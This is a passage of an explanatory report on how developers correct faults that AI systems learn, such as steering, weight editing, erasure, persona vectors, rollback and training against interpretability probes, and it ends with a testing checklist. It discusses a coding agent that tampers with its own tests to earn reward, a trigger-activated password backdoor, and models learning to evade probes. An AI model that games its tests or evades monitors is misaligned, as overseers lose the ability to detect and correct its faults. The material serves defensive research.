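The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the legal duty to conflict with the shortcuts they observed. An employer can appoint a reviewer and provide a stop button, but the reviewer also needs enough time and knowledge to recognise when to use it.

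## Correcting what a system has learned

Suppose an audit finds that a self-directed coding program has learned to tamper with the tests that score it. The developer can change the program's activations, its weights or its training, return to an earlier version, or stop it from learning further. These corrections differ in the resources they require and in how easily the developer can undo them.

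| Correction | What the developer does | Cost | Reversible? | Common side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activations while the system runs | Low | Yes, immediately | Weaker performance on other tasks; changes in what the system refuses to do |
| Editing or erasing | Changes selected weights | Moderate, since someone has to find the right weights | Only with a copy of the old weights | Damage to related knowledge; the erased knowledge may return |
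| Retraining | Changes the data or reward and trains again | High | Only with an old checkpoint | Unplanned changes in what the system learns from the remaining data |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier checkpoint | Storage, plus the training lost | Yes, if the later version still exists | Loss of useful learning; the fault may return |
| Stopping | Freezes the weights and any stored memory | Low | Yes | The fault remains, and the system no longer adapts |

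### Steering a running system

To steer a model, a developer usually takes its average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracts its average on examples of the unwanted one. This gives a vector v, which the developer adds to each activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If candid replies average (1, 2) and flattering ones (3, 1), then v is (−2, 1), and adding it once turns a typical flattering activation into a typical candid one. But the same change applies to every reply, so an activation that was already candid moves from (1, 2) to (−1, 3), a state that may never occur in normal use. Strong steering can therefore damage a model's other abilities.

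*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured this damage in four language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Raj steered each model towards and away from seven behaviours, giving 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each combination, Raj picked the steering strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering any of three general test scores by more than a set amount, then tried that strength on new questions.

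The changes in behaviour carried over almost perfectly to new questions. On average, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the original questions and 12.4 on the new ones, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Protecting the models' abilities was harder. When ability was allowed to drop by one point, 32 combinations had no usable steering strength, and only 9 of the other 24 passed on both behaviour and ability. With a three-point allowance, 40 of 55 passed. Raj notes that the one-point test is strict enough for small samples to cause some of the failures.

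Abilities outside the three protected tests also declined. At the three-point setting, scores on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average. The test had only 64 questions, though, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. Steering for or against hallucination (making up facts) moved multiple-choice answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. But when the models wrote freely, their hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4 whichever way Raj steered. A developer who tested only multiple-choice answers could therefore have approved a correction that slightly increased hallucination in free writing.

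Steering that works on average can also fail on individual inputs. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Tan and colleagues found that steering has a strong effect on some inputs, but no effect or the opposite of the intended effect on others. Rewording a prompt can weaken the effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering for unrelated behaviours made models easier to jailbreak. In the same paper, a learned adjustment to the vectors removed much of this harm with little change in general test scores. Barez and colleagues recommend combining steering with other corrections rather than relying on it alone for safety.

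### Editing and erasing knowledge

Editing changes the weights themselves. The survey by Barez and colleagues illustrates one method, ROME, with a model that reveals an administrator's password when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. The developer adds noise to the prompt until the model no longer produces the password, then restores the normal activation at one layer at a time. The layer that does most to bring the password back is the one to edit. In simplified form, the edit is

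W′ = W + ukᵀ

where W is a table of weights in that layer, k is the pattern the trigger produces there, and u is the change the developer wants in the layer's output. For an input pattern x, the edit adds u multiplied by k · x. If k is (1, 0), the pattern (1, 0) receives the full change and (0, 1) receives none, but (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of it. An edit to one fact can therefore disturb others that the network stores in a similar way.

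According to the survey, the editing methods ROME and its successor MEMIT substantially harmed models' general abilities, though newer methods such as AlphaEdit have largely reduced the damage. A precise edit can insert a falsehood as easily as remove one, so an auditor should ask for a record of every edit.

Another method, PISCES, erases a whole concept, such as biological toxins. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features for the concept, looks for the weights that write those features into the activations, and rebuilds those weights with the features reversed. Barez and colleagues report that this lowers the model's accuracy on the concept almost to chance and does less damage elsewhere than earlier methods. But PISCES can erase only concepts that the autoencoder has features for, and autoencoders often miss rare ones.

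#### Whether erased knowledge is gone

A model that fails every question about toxins after an erasure may still have the knowledge. Evidence in the survey suggests that the usual erasure methods stop a model from expressing knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning on negative examples and removing individual neurons often suppress a concept that the model can later relearn. Safety training can also suppress behaviour without removing it, and further training on unrelated tasks sometimes brings that behaviour back.

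Keeping knowledge out from the start seems to work better. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion weights. According to the survey, the models still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But a model with a search tool can still look up a subject it never learned.

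An auditor can test whether knowledge has been erased from a model by trying to train it back in. If the erased model regains the knowledge in 200 training steps, while a similar model that never had it needs 5,000, most of the knowledge probably survived. If both need about 5,000, that is much better evidence that the knowledge is gone. The comparison model should have similar general training, because training in chemistry, for example, would help either model learn about toxins.

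A self-directed learning system may relearn an erased habit on its own. If a coding program still earns a reward for tampering with tests, it can rediscover the habit through practice, even after a perfect erasure. The developer also has to stop the tampering from being rewarded.

### Changing how the system trains

O'Brien and colleagues filtered a finished dataset, but the developer of a self-directed learning system would have to filter each new batch of experience, or change the tasks or rewards that generate it. Filtering can also have unexpected effects. The survey describes work by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of what remained.

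With gradient routing, developers confine what a model learns about a chosen subject to one part of the network, which they can later switch off. This could suit a system whose data nobody can screen in advance, but someone still has to identify the relevant data as it arrives.

#### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's activations that represents a character trait, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Chen and colleagues (2025) developed an automated way to extract one from a description of the trait. As in steering, the model answers the same questions once while flattering the user and once while being candid, and the difference between its average activations in the two cases gives a direction for sycophancy.

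Before training, a developer can screen the data by measuring how far each example's activations point along this direction. If most examples scored about 0.5 and a few scored 4, those few would deserve a closer look. Barez and colleagues report that this can flag both whole datasets and individual examples that would induce a trait, and that shifts along the direction during fine-tuning correlate strongly with changes in the model's character. A developer could screen each batch of a system's self-generated data this way, but only for traits that someone has thought to describe.

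Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, in which the developer adds the unwanted trait's vector during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training data would raise a model's sycophancy score from 1 to 3. If the vector supplies the extra 2, training should change the weights less, and the score should return to about 1 when the developer removes the vector.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this independently on three models. Fine-tuning on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination raised the models' scores for these traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table gives the scores with the strongest preventative steering, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench benchmark.

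| Model | Sycophancy with steering | Hallucination with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded after training on hallucination data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 95% | 61% without steering, 22% with it |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 77% | 72% without steering, 4% with it |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 70% | 91% without steering, 6% with it |

The steering limited the traits but did not prevent them. Steering against hallucination affected the models' refusals more than it affected hallucination. This side effect was beneficial, and Tang and colleagues suggest that it came largely from counteracting damage the hallucination data had done to refusals.

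Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench, while the share of unsafe answers on another benchmark fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be noise. General knowledge scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength varied, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the changes in safety.

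Two other studies help show how widely persona vectors could be used. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early checkpoints generally still steered the finished chat models, which suggests that vectors may keep working in systems that continue to learn. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not extract directions for some traits, and that some pairs of traits interfered with each other when researchers steered both.

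#### Counterfactual reflection training

Gurnee and colleagues tried to improve a model's conduct by training it on what it would say if someone interrupted it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they describe the procedure for Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. Take 10,000 tasks, let the model start each one, and stop it at a random point.
2. Add a question that invites reflection, such as what the most honest thing to do now would be.
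3. Show the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and have it write a reflection that applies the relevant ones to its task.
4. Remove the principles and train the model to produce the reflection from the task and question alone.

The training never shows the model the improved behaviour itself. If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, as the J-lens research suggests, learning to talk about honesty at some point in a task should make it more honest at that point, even if nobody interrupts it.

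The researchers tested this without asking the model to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. In the other, it played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden order to deceive people. Scores ranged from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully dishonest). The researchers then erased the J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training, 176 words for the first test and 63 for the second.

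| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, directions erased | Trained, directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the invented-bug test, erasing the directions reversed 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement and left the original model unchanged. This is strong evidence that the representations the training added caused most of the gain. On the other test, erasure reversed 0.18 of the 0.33 improvement but also made the original model less honest by 0.10, so some of that reversal may be general damage. The trained model also kept a clear advantage. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the gain depends on words outside their list or on changes the lens does not capture.

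### Going back or stopping

The surest way to remove a fault from the weights is to restore a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared. The system then loses everything useful it has learned since that checkpoint. The developer also has to restore or clear whatever the system stored outside its weights. Otherwise, a self-play program would resume training on games that the faulty version played, and an agent might keep a harmful skill in its library.

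Barez and colleagues recommend changing the training conditions before resuming from an earlier checkpoint. The fault may well return if the rewards and tasks stay the same. Stopping all learning gives the developer time to find the cause but doesn't remove the fault, so the system may need restrictions or steering if it stays in use.

### Training on interpretability readings

A developer who has a probe for test tampering could use it in training and penalise the system whenever the probe responds:

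L = L_task + λs(h)

Here L_task measures failure at the task, s(h) is the probe's score for activation h, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training can reduce this penalty by removing the tampering, or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects it. If tampering earns a reward, removing it loses that reward, while changing the activations may lose almost none of it. A low score then shows that training reduced what the probe detects, but not necessarily that it reduced tampering.

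As described earlier, training a model against a fixed probe changed its activations so that they evaded the probe. Training against some probes can also make others less effective. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) trained a model to evade probes for 11 harmless concepts, such as HTML and Finnish, when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The trigger also weakened safety probes that the training had not used. This shows that evasion can spread to other probes, but because the researchers taught evasion on purpose, the result doesn't show that ordinary training causes it.

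These results are a reason to keep some measurements out of training. Training on a measurement can teach a system to evade it without fixing the underlying problem. A developer who trains on every available measurement has no independent evidence that the correction worked.

There is also a good case for training on readings. Rewarding good outputs has the same weakness, since a system can learn to produce outputs that only look good to the grader. A reading may expose a fault when people cannot judge the output, and a developer who refuses to train on it may have no other way to correct the system. Fitting a new probe may also repair the damage from this training, as the fixed-probe experiment suggests.

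Developers can also use what they know about a model's representations without penalising the model for what an interpretability tool reads from them. Preventative steering adds a vector to the model's activations during training, and counterfactual reflection training scores only the text of the model's reflection. Reflection training still makes words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more prominent in the J-lens, so finding those words after training is weaker evidence that the model is honest.

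A reasonable compromise is to train on some readings and reserve others, which use different methods, layers and examples, for testing. The developer should also limit how often they use the reserved readings to choose which version to keep. If 20 corrections had all failed to work, but each had an independent 10% chance of passing a reserved test, at least one would pass about 88% of the time, and choosing that one because it passed would be a form of training on the test.

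### Predicting side effects before approval

Someone who has to approve a correction would benefit from knowing its side effects first. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez's research agenda from the University of Oxford, proposes a system to provide this information but reports no results.

In one of the agenda's examples, a doctor notices that a medical model gives too much weight to a patient's age when it recommends against surgery. An AI agent would find the parts of the model responsible, prepare several corrections and test each one on a separate set of cases. It would measure how often each correction fixed the problem and how much it changed related and unrelated abilities. Suppressing everything related to age, for example, might fix the most cases but also remove legitimate concerns about elderly patients. The doctor would then see the proposed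 correction with its predicted effects, and approve or reject it before the agent changed the model permanently.

These predictions could cover only the abilities the agent tested. Raj's steered models lost mathematical ability that the three protected tests did not measure, and the same could happen here. According to the agenda, corrections should also be hard to undo because they remove the parts of the model that produce the behaviour. That depends on finding all of those parts, including any duplicates.

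The proposal also includes training the medical model against the answers of a second model, the investigator. The investigator would answer questions about the medical model's activations, such as whether a patient's hair colour is influencing a decision. The agent could adjust the medical model's weights until the investigator answered "no", then ask it the same question on test cases to confirm the correction. A "no" on those cases would be weak evidence, because the training aimed to produce that answer. Barez also plans to test the model's behaviour and search for substitutes for hair colour, which would be more convincing.

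### A checklist for testing a correction

Several of these tests come from Barez's agenda, and the others follow from the experiments above. The developer should decide what counts as failure before making the change and keep a copy of the old version.

| Test | How to run it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Use new cases, reworded prompts and free text as well as multiple choice | The fix works only on the original examples |
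| Substitutes | Look for other routes to the same result, such as date of birth in place of age | The old behaviour returns in another form |
| Other abilities | Include some that played no part in choosing the correction | A loss larger than the agreed limit |
| Safety | Use several benchmarks | Any of them gets clearly worse, even if the average improves |
| Comparison | Make a random change of the same size, or retrain on harmless data | The comparison version improves just as much |
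| Cause | Reverse the supposed correction inside the model | The improvement remains, so something else produced it |
| Independent reading | Use a method that played no part in the correction | It still detects the fault |
| Resistance | Try adversarial prompts and brief retraining, and compare with a model that never had the fault | The fault returns much faster than the other model learns it |
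| Further learning | Let the system resume learning in a closed test, and repeat the checks at intervals | The fault returns under the new rewards or tasks |
| The tests themselves | Introduce a known side effect on purpose | The tests miss it |
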